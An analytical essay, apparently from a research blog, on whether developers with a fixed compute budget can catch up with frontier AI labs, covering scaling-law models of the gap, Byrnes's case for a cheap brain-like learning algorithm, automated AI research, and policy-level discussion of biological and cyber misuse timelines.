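| 0 | 1× | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3× | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.4 |
| 3.5 | 47× | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 729× | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 59,000× | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 4.4 |

The gap peaks near 0.21 after about three and a half years, then falls to about 0.10 by year ten, even though the leader is by then using 59,000 times as much compute. Setting the derivative of ΔL to zero gives the time of the peak:

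t = ln[ln(g_a g_h g_i) / ln(g_a g_h)] / (α ln g_i)

Year 0 is when the small developer's budget was enough to train a leading model. For $1 million, that was between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, so the formula suggests that a developer spending $1 million per run was furthest behind, measured by loss, around 2023.

The date of the peak is sensitive to α. If α is 0.093, as Gundlach's other study found for modern transformers, the gap in the example would peak after 5.7 years and still be 0.18 in year ten. With an older exponent of 0.057, from OpenAI's 2020 scaling research, it would peak after around ten years.

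The small developer can also fall further behind in time while the gap in loss shrinks. In the example, its delay grows by five months every year. That can't continue indefinitely, because a leader that began at $1 million would be spending $59 billion on a single run by year ten. If the leader's spending stopped growing, the delay would stop growing too. If the leader kept a constant 500-fold compute advantage, about that of Grok 4 over a $1 million run, and shared progress continued at the same rate, the small developer would stay about four and a half years behind.

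### Does a small difference in loss matter?

Gundlach and colleagues estimate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts human text better. To be right 95% of the time, the observer would need about 2.65/ΔL tokens on average. In the worked example, this is 13 tokens at the peak and 27 in year ten. A person would need far more text, but the models remain easy to distinguish in principle.

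Some small differences in loss may also reflect large differences in ability. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so a model that learns arithmetic improves its average loss only slightly. The paper acknowledges this and expresses uncertainty about whether its argument applies to models that learn through reinforcement learning or from synthetic data. It argues that models converge because only a limited number of abilities help to predict human text. A model that learns by solving new problems has no such limit, and the leading developers increasingly train their models this way.

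They also extended the argument to benchmarks by fitting an S-shaped curve to scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The scores of the leader and its followers start close together, separate, then converge near the top of the scale. If a task requires several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasts longer. This suggests that the gap depends on how it is measured, which is a problem for the whole argument.

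### Bounded and unbounded measures

A year later, in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) worked out which measures converge. The earlier paper's three authors also co-wrote this one, so it substantially qualifies their own claim.

They write performance as a function P(C) of effective compute. It must be smooth and must never fall when compute rises. The small developer's compute grows by a factor of a each year and the leader's by a larger factor b, both above 1. Their question is whether the difference

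P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀)

goes to zero as time passes.

If P can't exceed some maximum, the gap always shrinks toward zero, because both developers' scores keep rising toward the same limit. A test scored from 0 to 100% is bounded in this way, and so is loss, because it can't fall below a certain level. The theorem holds however much faster the leader's compute grows.

For an unbounded measure, the gap disappears if and only if

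P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞

so P must grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (The theorem also requires the slope of P against log log C to eventually keep rising or keep falling.) The first logarithm turns the two computes into t log b + log C₀ and t log a + log C₀, whose ratio approaches log b / log a. The second turns that ratio into a constant difference. A measure that grew exactly like log log C would therefore leave a permanent gap, which is about 0.58 with the growth rates in the worked example.

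Very few useful quantities grow that slowly. When compute rises from 10^20 to 10^40 FLOP, its double logarithm goes only from 3.8 to 4.5. The gap between these two developers would widen steadily on a measure that gains a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase in compute, as Epoch AI's capability scale roughly does.

Benchmark accuracy and task length show how closely related measures can behave in opposite ways. Suppose a task has n independent steps and a model fails each with probability ε. Its chance of finishing is (1 − ε)^n, so the longest task it can finish with probability q has

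n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q / ε

steps. Accuracy on a single step can't exceed 100%, and the two developers' accuracies converge. But n grows without limit as ε approaches zero. If the error rate is proportional to reducible loss, the leader in the worked example can handle tasks about 5.4 times as long in year ten, compared with 1.8 times at the peak of the loss gap. At the example's exponent, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute.

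Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person an hour. They assume that the frontier horizon doubles every seven months and that a small developer matched the frontier when GPT-4 came out. With their published constants, the leader succeeds on four-hour tasks 87% of the time in early 2028, compared with 41% for the small developer. By 2033 the success rates are almost 100% and 92%. Over those five years, the leader's time horizon grows from 37 hours to about 14,000, and the small developer's from under 3 hours to 67. METR's figures from January 2026 show a faster doubling since 2024, so the dates are only illustrative.

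The right measure depends on what the user needs. A programmer who checks an AI system's work every few hours cares about accuracy over that span and would eventually notice little difference between the two models, but one who wants to hand over the longest possible project would always prefer the leader's model.

### How long the long run might be

The theorem doesn't establish when a gap will close or how large it will be in the meantime. Fogelson and colleagues note that secret methods would slow convergence on bounded measures but not prevent it, as long as the small developer still makes some progress.

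The delay could be long. If efficiency improved 1.57× a year, as in Patel's experiment, and cheaper chips added 1.3×, a small developer's effective compute would double each year instead of quadrupling. If the leader's effective compute still grew twelvefold a year, the loss gap in the example would peak at 0.44 after 4.6 years and still be 0.32 in year ten. Scale-dependent gains would have a similar effect, since they act like additional compute for the leader.

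The assumption that performance never falls as compute rises seems reasonable, at least after post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that the best scores developers achieved after post-training rose steadily with pre-training compute, along S-shaped curves. Before post-training, models trained with more compute sometimes scored lower than those trained with less.

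### What has happened to the gap

The theory has had no direct test, because nobody has tracked a developer that trained on a fixed budget for years while the leaders increased theirs. Gundlach and colleagues used parameter counts as a rough substitute for training compute and found that the gap seemed constant or growing, but they considered the data inconclusive. When they compared the best models overall with those costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use, scores on a harder version of MMLU converged quickly. This convergence is evidence about the cost of running a model, which has fallen partly because of distillation.

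Epoch AI has published scores for models that fit on one gaming graphics card, which is another fixed limit on the compute for running models. For each test, the table compares their best score by the date given with the best score from a frontier model.

| Models released by the end of | GPQA Diamond: gaming card | GPQA Diamond: frontier | Gap | Artificial Analysis Index: gaming card | Artificial Analysis Index: frontier | Gap |
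|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 36 | 54 | 18 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| December 2024 | 57.5 | 75 | 17.5 | 32 | 52 | 20 |
| July 2025 | 74 | 87 | 13 | 53 | 68 | 15 |

The GPQA gap narrowed as frontier scores approached the top of the scale, while the index gap widened and then narrowed. Both patterns are compatible with the theory, but three dates aren't enough to confirm it. Small models are also more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, and large companies trained most of these models.

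The clearest examples of open models catching up with closed ones come from older tests. Cloutier and colleagues report average scores on four benchmarks, scaled so that the era's best result on each counts as 100. On this measure, Meta's open Llama 2 scored 39.9, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, the open model DeepSeek V3 had reached 94.1, almost level with GPT-4o's 95.5. But that same month OpenAI released o1, which opened a new gap on harder tests, scoring 52 on the Artificial Analysis Index compared with GPT-4o's 30.

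On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which is designed to keep measuring progress when individual tests become too easy, the gap between open and closed models has stayed about the same. It averaged around 7 points in the October 2025 analysis and 8 points between January and May 2026, an increase too small to show a trend. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Epoch AI's four-month lag is shorter mainly because it is based on a generous test. For comparison, Chinese models have trailed American ones by between four and fourteen months since 2023.

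A steady gap on this index is better for the followers than the worked example predicts. But the developers of the best open models have raised their spending and learned from the leaders' models, so their success doesn't show that a fixed budget would have been enough.

Tests can also miss part of the leaders' advantage. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that differences between frontier models often become clearer when each model can use a lot of computation per task. A test with a low limit may make two models look equal when one could do much more with more computation.

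### If useful capability has a ceiling

Suppose in the worked example nobody benefits from reducing the loss below 0.2. The leader reaches that threshold after 4.2 years and the small developer after 7.5, when the leader's advantage in quality ends. If the threshold is 0.1 instead, the leader reaches it after 6 years and the small developer after 10.8. A lower threshold therefore lengthens the lead and postpones its end.

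Chess already has a ceiling of this kind for anyone who only wants to beat people. A cheap smartphone can defeat the world champion, so a stronger program makes no practical difference. But strength still matters when programs play each other. In the usual statistical model, a player of strength γ₁ beats one of strength γ₂ with probability γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂), and strength grows as a power of compute. If two programs both keep getting stronger, each will eventually win almost every game against humans, but the one whose compute grows faster will win an increasing share of the games between them, unless perfect play leads to a draw.

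AGI is a fixed level of ability, so reaching it is more like beating a game's human world champion than beating its best program. If shared progress continues for long enough, a small actor will be able to train an AGI, however capable the leaders' systems are by then. How much this helps the small actor depends on whether abilities well beyond the human range are valuable. They probably are in research and wherever AI systems compete directly, such as in trading or computer security. In routine office work, extra ability is more likely to stop adding much value beyond some level.

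Compute would still be an advantage at a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues point out that a large developer could run more copies of an equally good model, or run them faster. In the example with the ceiling at 0.2, a leader that kept expanding would have about 4,000 times the small developer's compute by the time their models were equally useful. Fogelson and colleagues leave open how much income the extra copies would bring. If they brought in very little, the leader would have no reason to keep tripling its spending, and the gap in compute would start to shrink.

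## Could a much cheaper learning algorithm be found, and by whom?

The delays worked out so far assume that developers keep improving the methods they already use. A different learning algorithm could shorten those delays by letting someone train an AGI for thousands of dollars. Steven Byrnes made the most detailed case for such an algorithm in 2025 and discussed it again in an interview in early 2026.

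Byrnes counts a system as AGI only if copies of it could found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. He doesn't expect language models ever to do this, however much developers enlarge or refine them.

### From the cortex to a graphics card

Byrnes starts with the cortex, which consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He thinks the units all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns vision, language and science from experience. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. If one of these theories were complete and correct, he argues, programmers could turn it into a simulation that did everything the cortex does. They have built only toy simulations, so he concludes that the algorithm is still undiscovered.

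He then argues that language models, by contrast, get most of their ability from imitation, since the word a model predicts is also the word it writes. A child who hears a word still has to work out how to move her mouth to say it. Children with no language to copy can also invent one with its own grammar, as deaf children did in Nicaragua. A language model trained on no language wouldn't start speaking. A reader objected that the programs in a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel had invented a simple shared code. But those programs were pursuing goals together, not imitating text, so the experiment fits Byrnes's distinction fairly well.

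Today's curves of capability against compute don't apply to a different algorithm. Drawing on his estimates of the brain's computation, Byrnes guesses that AGI would take a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which would cost $20,000 at the price used earlier. He also says that one gaming graphics card might be enough if its owner waited many months. These guesses don't quite match, since an RTX 4090 at full speed would need more than seven years for 2 × 10^22 FLOP, but a small actor could afford either option.

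Finally, Byrnes thinks that once the new method does anything impressive, getting from there to superintelligence, meaning a system that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field, will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in the *AI 2027* scenario. He argues that a system that can't borrow human knowledge by imitation has to reach human understanding on its own, and that anything that could stop it from passing human level would probably have stopped it much earlier. He compares it to AlphaZero, which was hard to get to the level of a skilled player but easy to take far beyond it.

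Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years doesn't include finding the algorithm, which researchers have failed to do in decades of work. He guesses that the new kind of AI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but says nobody knows. His estimate therefore suggests that a small team could do the remaining work once the algorithm is found, but it is little help in judging whether such a team could find it.

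In the 2026 interview, he still expected the method to go from obscurity to superintelligence in two years at most. He added that its reinforcement learning could be quite ordinary, and that the advance could come from a better way to learn a model of the world. He refused to say more because he doesn't think the world is ready for such an AI. That is understandable, but it means outsiders can't check the most important part of his case.

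### Why hasn't anyone found it?

The most obvious objection, which Byrnes associates with Paul Christiano, is that if a much better method existed, someone would already have found it, given the money at stake. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have happened years earlier are rare in technologies with huge profit potential, though he offers a few examples, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that no one has proved despite a $1 million prize, and whose proof might turn out to be short.

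The suitcase is a poor comparison, since nobody was spending billions on luggage research. The Riemann hypothesis is better, because many able people have worked on it and an elegant answer may still exist. But it has also been unsolved for over 150 years, so the comparison gives little support to any particular date for brain-like AI.

A stronger version of the objection is that a new algorithm would be developed gradually. Early versions would be inefficient, but their developers could compensate with more chips or more copies, and sell the results. Investors would notice, and large companies would join in long before anyone reached AGI on a graphics card.

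Byrnes replies that progress would be gradual only if some bottleneck let the system do impressive work but kept it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research, and he can't think of one. Early versions may also look useless, because they must compete with language models that already do a great deal. In the interview he compared the situation to aeroplanes and rockets. Inventing a heat shield brings a rocket closer but doesn't improve any aeroplane, so people who judge inventions by how well aeroplanes fly will miss it.

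Past advances in neural networks gave specialists some warning but surprised almost everyone else. Banks used neural networks to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s, yet most AI researchers largely ignored them until AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012. In Go, networks that predicted experts' moves could beat older programs such as GNU Go by late 2014, more than a year before DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A new learning algorithm would probably show similar early signs, and a large company with a good research staff is more likely than a hobbyist to notice and act on them.

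### Do present networks already have the brain's trick?

Since 2017, researchers have proposed several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM. One critic of Byrnes pointed out that these match the transformer without clearly beating it. If very different designs all perform about equally well, the limit may be data and scale, in which case there would be no undiscovered algorithm that does much better.

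Another reader answered that the limit could come from what the designs have in common. Developers train all of them to predict text by making small corrections to their parameters. Swapping the network while keeping that training method doesn't test Byrnes's proposal, which is a different way of learning. The near-tie is good evidence that no easy gain remains in the arrangement of the layers, but it is much weaker evidence about other ways to learn.

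The same critic cited Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning and believes that research on artificial networks has already uncovered many of the cortex's working principles. A reader who had modelled other parts of the brain made a milder claim. He thought the cortex and the transformer do roughly the same thing, building a general model of the world by prediction, and that the important differences lie in older brain structures that language models lack. If so, AGI might be a language model with extra parts, and training it would still be expensive.

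Byrnes answers that nobody has a theory of the cortex that works when programmed. He adds that language models need far more data than people do, by his estimate tens of thousands of human lifetimes' worth. The resemblance Millidge describes could be real and Byrnes could still be right, because two systems can form similar internal pictures of the world but learn them at very different speeds. But a small actor has to pay for compute, and the gap in data doesn't show that the gap in compute is equally large.

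### Will language models get there first?

Byrnes used to say that language models would plateau. In 2026 he dropped the word because it suggests that they stop improving altogether, and he now compares them to chess engines, which keep getting better at chess. He admitted that what the models can do would probably have surprised him.

The results contradict any simple prediction of a stall. METR estimates that GPT-4 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half minutes. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, that task length was at least 16 hours, about the longest METR's tasks can reliably measure.

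Byrnes now makes a narrower claim. He doubts that millions of language models sealed in a data centre could do what people did over thousands of years. People invented language, mathematics and industry with no outside teacher, each generation building on the ideas of the last. A model can use a new idea while the idea is in its prompt, but he thinks long chains of new ideas have to be stored in the parameters, and that current methods can't do this reliably.

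He thinks reinforcement learning doesn't change this much. A model may write thousands of words before it learns only whether the answer was right, so each attempt teaches it little. He cites a paper which found that, given a thousand tries, the model could usually produce the same answers before this training. Picking one answer out of a thousand takes about ten bits of information, since 2^10 is 1,024. He cautions that outside researchers may not know the best methods used inside the companies.

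A reader suggested that a company could get around this problem by training each new model on the best work of the previous one, much as people pass on knowledge by teaching the next generation. Byrnes expects mistakes to accumulate, with each model learning its predecessor's errors more confidently. Another reader replied that experiments and human review could catch them. The plan has the best chance in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check much of the work in those fields.

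METR's tasks last hours, and Byrnes's doubts are about months and years, so the 2026 results don't refute him. But they make his position less useful for forecasting, because a model could take over most office work even if he is right. He suggested a fairly cheap test in which a person spends a year inventing an unusual programming language, keeps it off the internet, and then compares their own skill in it with a coding agent's. Byrnes guesses that the agent would do worse.

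If he is wrong and language models do reach AGI, the companies with the largest training runs will probably build it. Someone might still discover the cheap algorithm later, but a small actor would then be competing with existing AGIs.

### Small networks that solve puzzles

Two very small models drew attention in 2025 because they beat far larger ones at ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a hidden rule, which the solver must apply to a new grid.

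Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, built the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters divided between a module that updates slowly and one that updates quickly. The model refines its answer over several rounds without writing out its reasoning in words. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung simplified the idea in the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has only 7 million parameters. In each of up to 16 rounds, a single two-layer network repeatedly updates a working state, then uses it to revise the answer.

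| Model | ARC-AGI-1, developers' figure | ARC-AGI-1, hidden puzzles | ARC-AGI-2, developers' figure | ARC-AGI-2, hidden puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 40% | 32% | 5% | 2% |
| TRM | 45% | 40% | 8% | 6% |

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, ran the tests on hidden ones. For comparison, Jolicoeur-Martineau listed DeepSeek-R1 at 16% on the first set and 1% on the second. Training TRM took about three days on four H100s, which would cost under $600 at $2 per chip-hour. Large language models have since scored far higher than both small models on these puzzles.

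ARC Prize also examined why HRM worked. Replacing its two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size made little difference, but refining the answer repeatedly helped a lot. HRM kept most of its score when the researchers trained it only on the examples from the puzzles it would be tested on. So it was mainly learning those particular puzzles, with help from many rotated and recoloured copies, and gained little from training on others.

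TRM relies on the same kind of training. Neither model can read a sentence, and each needs new training for a new kind of problem. They show that a good method can make up for a thousandfold or greater difference in size on a narrow task with clear answers, much as KataGo saved compute in Go. They are weak evidence for a general learner that needs little compute, because AGI has to apply what it learns from one kind of problem to another.

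### Expensive bets on cheap learning

Several new companies are looking for a general method. Flapping Airplanes has raised the most money. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that the company raised $1 billion in October 2026, after $180 million in January, and has no product on sale. According to The Decoder, the company is willing to replace gradient descent, the step-by-step correction of parameters used to train nearly all neural networks.

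Its nearer-term work is less radical. According to Stanciuc, the founders told Bloomberg that they are rewriting the software that runs Nvidia's chips, and that even 10% more performance from each chip would be very valuable. A gain of that size would save a large company roughly $100 million on a billion-dollar computing bill, but would save a small actor only about $100,000 on a $1 million run.

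Jerry Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 after seven years and founded Core Automation. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports that he wants models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience, and that the company plans to get there partly by having AI agents do its research. Early reports said he was seeking $500 million to $1 billion. Sacra's *Core Automation* lists a first round of $100 million and talks in May 2026 about raising another $300 million to $500 million.

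Flourish is closest to Byrnes's picture. It maps real neurons and their connections, hoping to find what its founders call the brain's "core algorithm". Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) reports that the company raised $500 million, wants its AI to run on 20 to 50 watts, and hasn't shown a working system. Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'* adds that the system is meant to learn continuously. A gaming card draws several hundred watts, so the power target may require new chips, and small actors would then have to wait until they could buy those chips.

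AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's company, raised about $1 billion in March 2026. LeCun has long argued that AI should learn to predict what happens in abstract terms, without predicting every word or pixel. Like Byrnes, he thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, but he doesn't expect the sudden jump that Byrnes does.

The four companies have raised nearly $2.8 billion, not counting Core Automation's later talks. At the earlier price, that would buy about 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for 2,800 human lifetimes of learning at Carlsmith's central estimate. If the algorithm were cheap to test and easy to recognise, they could try a great many candidates. Investors evidently expect much of the money to be spent on researchers and failed experiments. A small actor could afford the final training run but couldn't pay for a search on this scale, so its best chance is to have a lucky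 idea or use one that someone else has published.

### Could AI systems find it first?

Coding agents already do much of the programming that AI research requires. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is an early indication of how much they can add. Language models propose changes to a program, a computer scores each version, and the models then work from the best ones. AlphaEvolve made one of the main calculations in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened training by about 1%. The agents in Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment, described earlier, saved about 2% of the training steps.

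Gains like these could feed on themselves. A more efficient model lets a company run more automated researchers on the same chips, and they can look for further gains. Economists describe the growth rate g of algorithmic efficiency A with a formula like

g = k R^λ / A^β

where R is the amount of research and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers speed things up, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If automated researchers do all the work on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so progress accelerates only if r = λ/β is greater than 1. In other words, each doubling of research has to produce more than one doubling of efficiency.

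Small differences in r greatly change how long a large efficiency gain takes. Suppose β is 1 and efficiency is improving tenfold a year when the loop begins. A 10,000-fold gain, enough to cut the cost of AGI in the earlier example from $10 billion to $1 million, would take about two years if r is 1.2, four years if r is 1, and about eleven and a half years if r is 0.8.

Nobody knows r for language models. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records of both effort and results. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a central value of 1.2 for AI software in 2025, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Values in that range could produce either a rapid acceleration or a feedback loop that soon fades.

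Researchers also need chips for experiments. If research depended equally on researchers and experimental compute, so that R was the square root of their product, r would have to exceed 2 with compute fixed. If extra researchers were useless without extra experiments, the loop would stop however good the researchers were.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute researchers for compute. Their basic model gave an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6, which means that researchers could replace compute quite easily. When they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with frontier models, the elasticity fell to about zero, which would make compute a hard limit. With data from only four companies, they couldn't tell which model was right.

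A brain-like algorithm might escape this limit. If researchers could test it on something like a mouse's lifetime of learning, for the $60 estimated earlier, the number of chips would hardly matter. But automated research currently works best when each change can be scored quickly. Like the heat shield in Byrnes's rocket comparison, one part of a brain-like algorithm might score badly until the other parts were ready, so a search like AlphaEvolve's would probably discard it. Automated researchers are therefore more likely, at first, to improve language models than to replace them.

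Byrnes expects language models to remain helpful tools, like search engines, and not to discover the new method by themselves. He adds that even if they did, the discovery would matter more to him than who made it. But the discoverer matters a good deal to small actors, because the largest companies can run the most automated researchers and would normally see the result first. If companies keep releasing open-weight models, smaller groups would have a similar tool within a year or so.

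### Who would hold it, and for how long?

Byrnes thinks such an algorithm would most likely come from researchers who experiment with toy models and post their papers and code online, in which case the discovery would hardly be secret. He estimates that once the method was known and developed, tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to train a superintelligence, so he expects rules aimed at giant data centres to achieve little.

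A start-up would have more reason to keep quiet, but it would also have to earn money. Stanciuc reports that Flapping Airplanes plans to eventually sell its technology to other companies. The start-up's investors include Nvidia and Alphabet's venture arm GV. GV also backs Flourish, and Nvidia backs Core Automation. Investors don't automatically see a company's code, but the large companies are well placed to buy any of these start-ups if the research succeeds.

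Past imitations suggest that a lead would last months if the developer announced its results. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI announced o1, and RoseTTAFold followed AlphaFold 2 by seven months. Both teams knew what to aim for because the original developers had announced their results. Someone who found a cheap algorithm and kept it secret could hold the lead for longer, since training a model with it on ten chips would attract no attention.

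The idea would be hard to keep secret, though. No single employee knows all of the thousands of data and engineering details that go into a frontier language model. But Byrnes's argument for a short development time depends on his algorithm being simple, in which case one person could memorize it and take it elsewhere. The secret might last from several months to a couple of years, but keeping it for that long would require a small, loyal team and no product.

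Even a few months' lead could be decisive on Byrnes's timetable, since he can imagine a single training run going from irrelevance to superintelligence. He also thinks a group that used its lead to proceed carefully would gain only months. If development took several years, the method would probably leak or be rediscovered by other groups before anyone had finished. The largest companies could then run it on the chips they already own, while a small actor would still have only ten chips.

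## Is a small developer's AI dangerous for what it can do or for how far it trails?

An AGI running on ten chips could do far less than the same system running in a large company's data centres. On the relative view, the small developer's system matters little, because stronger systems run by others could detect its activity, outcompete it or defend against it. On the absolute view, some harms require only a fixed level of ability. A system that can help someone start an epidemic can still do so after others have built a much better one.

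The disagreement resembles Fogelson and colleagues' distinction between bounded measures, on which followers catch up, and unbounded ones, on which the leader can stay ahead. Most dangers involve some of each, so the answer depends on the type of harm and how quickly people can put a defence in place.

### The time available to prepare

Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to spread as useful ones do, from the largest developer to smaller companies and then to individuals. By the time a smaller company reaches one dangerous capability, the leader has a more dangerous one. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between the leader's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to many others a "critical period". In this period, the leader can warn governments and use its better model to build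 defences, such as tools that find security flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

The useful part of the critical period can be shorter than the gap between developers, because it starts only when somebody notices the capability. Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous abilities may be discovered only after a model is widely available. The leading developer may also not be the first to reach a dangerous capability. They give the example of the first AlphaFold, which took about 10^20 FLOP to train, or $100 at the price used earlier. Specialised biological models might therefore become dangerous without a large training run.

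Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues against trying to indefinitely keep dangerous models from spreading. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

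Toner would use the buffer to train the operators of power grids and water systems, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Briefly delaying the release of open-weight models would lengthen the buffer, as would better forecasts of what the next models can do. She accepts that defenders can sometimes use a frontier model against a weaker one, but treats this as one part of adaptation. She also warns that the buffer may be too short.

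*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides adaptation into avoiding a harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. To counter emails that trick employees into revealing passwords, a company can make staff contact details harder to find, install software that flags suspicious messages, and plant false documents so that stolen files are less useful. Of these measures, only the software gets much better with a stronger AI model.

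A simple formula shows what matters for timing. Suppose a defence takes D months to develop and deploy, forecasts give W months' warning before the leader reaches a capability, and small actors reach it L months after the leader. If work starts at the warning, people are unprotected for

D − W − L

months, or not at all if the result is zero or less. With a three-year defence, six months' warning and a six-month lag, they are unprotected for two years. How much better the leader's model is doesn't appear in the formula. It helps only if a better model makes the defence quicker to build or deploy.

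L also depends on the fastest route available to a small actor. In the earlier example, an AGI that first cost $10 billion could be built for $1 million four years later if costs fell tenfold a year. But a small actor who can download an open-weight model waits only months.

The two views differ more when progress is faster. If ability on some measure doubles every six months, a leader that is six months ahead has twice the ability of its followers. If it doubles every two months, the same leader has eight times their ability, but everyone else still has only six months to prepare before the followers reach the leader's current level.

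### Would the strongest actors protect everyone?

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes raises the relative view as an objection to his own argument. If a gaming PC can run a human-level AGI, a data centre can run something far beyond human level, so perhaps only the balance of power between careless individuals and large, responsible organisations matters. He replies that the large organisations may not protect everyone else, because they might not try, they might fail to coordinate, or attack might be inherently easier than defence.

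Byrnes compares this to gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus in ways that can make it more transmissible or more deadly. He thinks governments should ban it but notes that they haven't, despite having plenty of clever people and power. Most of those people are working on other things, a few have tried and failed, and some have made the problem worse. Yudkowsky made a similar point in a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, noting that even the Covid-19 pandemic didn't lead to a ban or to massive investment in fast defences.

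The comparison is good evidence that powerful institutions can neglect a danger, but weaker evidence that they would do so once attacks had begun. Scientists disagree about whether gain-of-function research does more harm than good, whereas nobody disputes that an attack on a hospital's computers is bad. Companies also lose money when criminals attack them, so such attacks are less likely to be neglected than preparation for a pandemic that may never come.

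Willing defenders might still be unable to act. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, adds that people may not trust a well-behaved AGI enough to give it the powers it would need. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* argues that the owners of a defensive AI system have to obey the law, so they may have no legal right to break into the computers a hostile system is running on.

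A commenter on *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* also gives an example of successful defence: public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secrets over an open network. Experts widely assumed it was impossible until it was invented in the 1970s, and it made online shopping practical. The commenter argues that without it, the internet might still have looked mostly safe, but only because people would have used it for far fewer things. A low rate of successful attacks can therefore hide how much people are giving up to avoid being attacked.

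### Biological misuse

There is fairly strong evidence that AI models know enough to be useful in a laboratory. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, finds that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. The government's announcement of the findings, DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that models help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't do before. But success at individual tasks doesn't establish that a novice could carry out every step of a dangerous project, which also takes materials, practice and time.

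Better AI gives defenders only limited help against biological threats. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. A better model could speed up vaccine design, but people would still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and get it to patients. Stockpiles and disease monitoring also take years to build.

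AISI's general estimate is that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to eight months. That is too little time to put most of these defences in place, so biological misuse fits the absolute view best. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a partial exception. It doesn't require better AI than the attacker has, and governments could mandate it sooner than they could prepare for a pandemic.

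### Cyber attack

Researchers have measured the lag directly for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared open-weight and closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index that Epoch AI compiled from cyber benchmarks.

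| Estimate | Open-weight models | Months behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| AISI's short tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 |
| AISI's simulated networks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

AISI puts less weight on the simulated networks because it has fewer of them. It also warned that open-weight models might not match the latest jump in ability, which came in April 2026 with two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The next major open-weight release, Kimi K3, didn't match it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models, although The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2.

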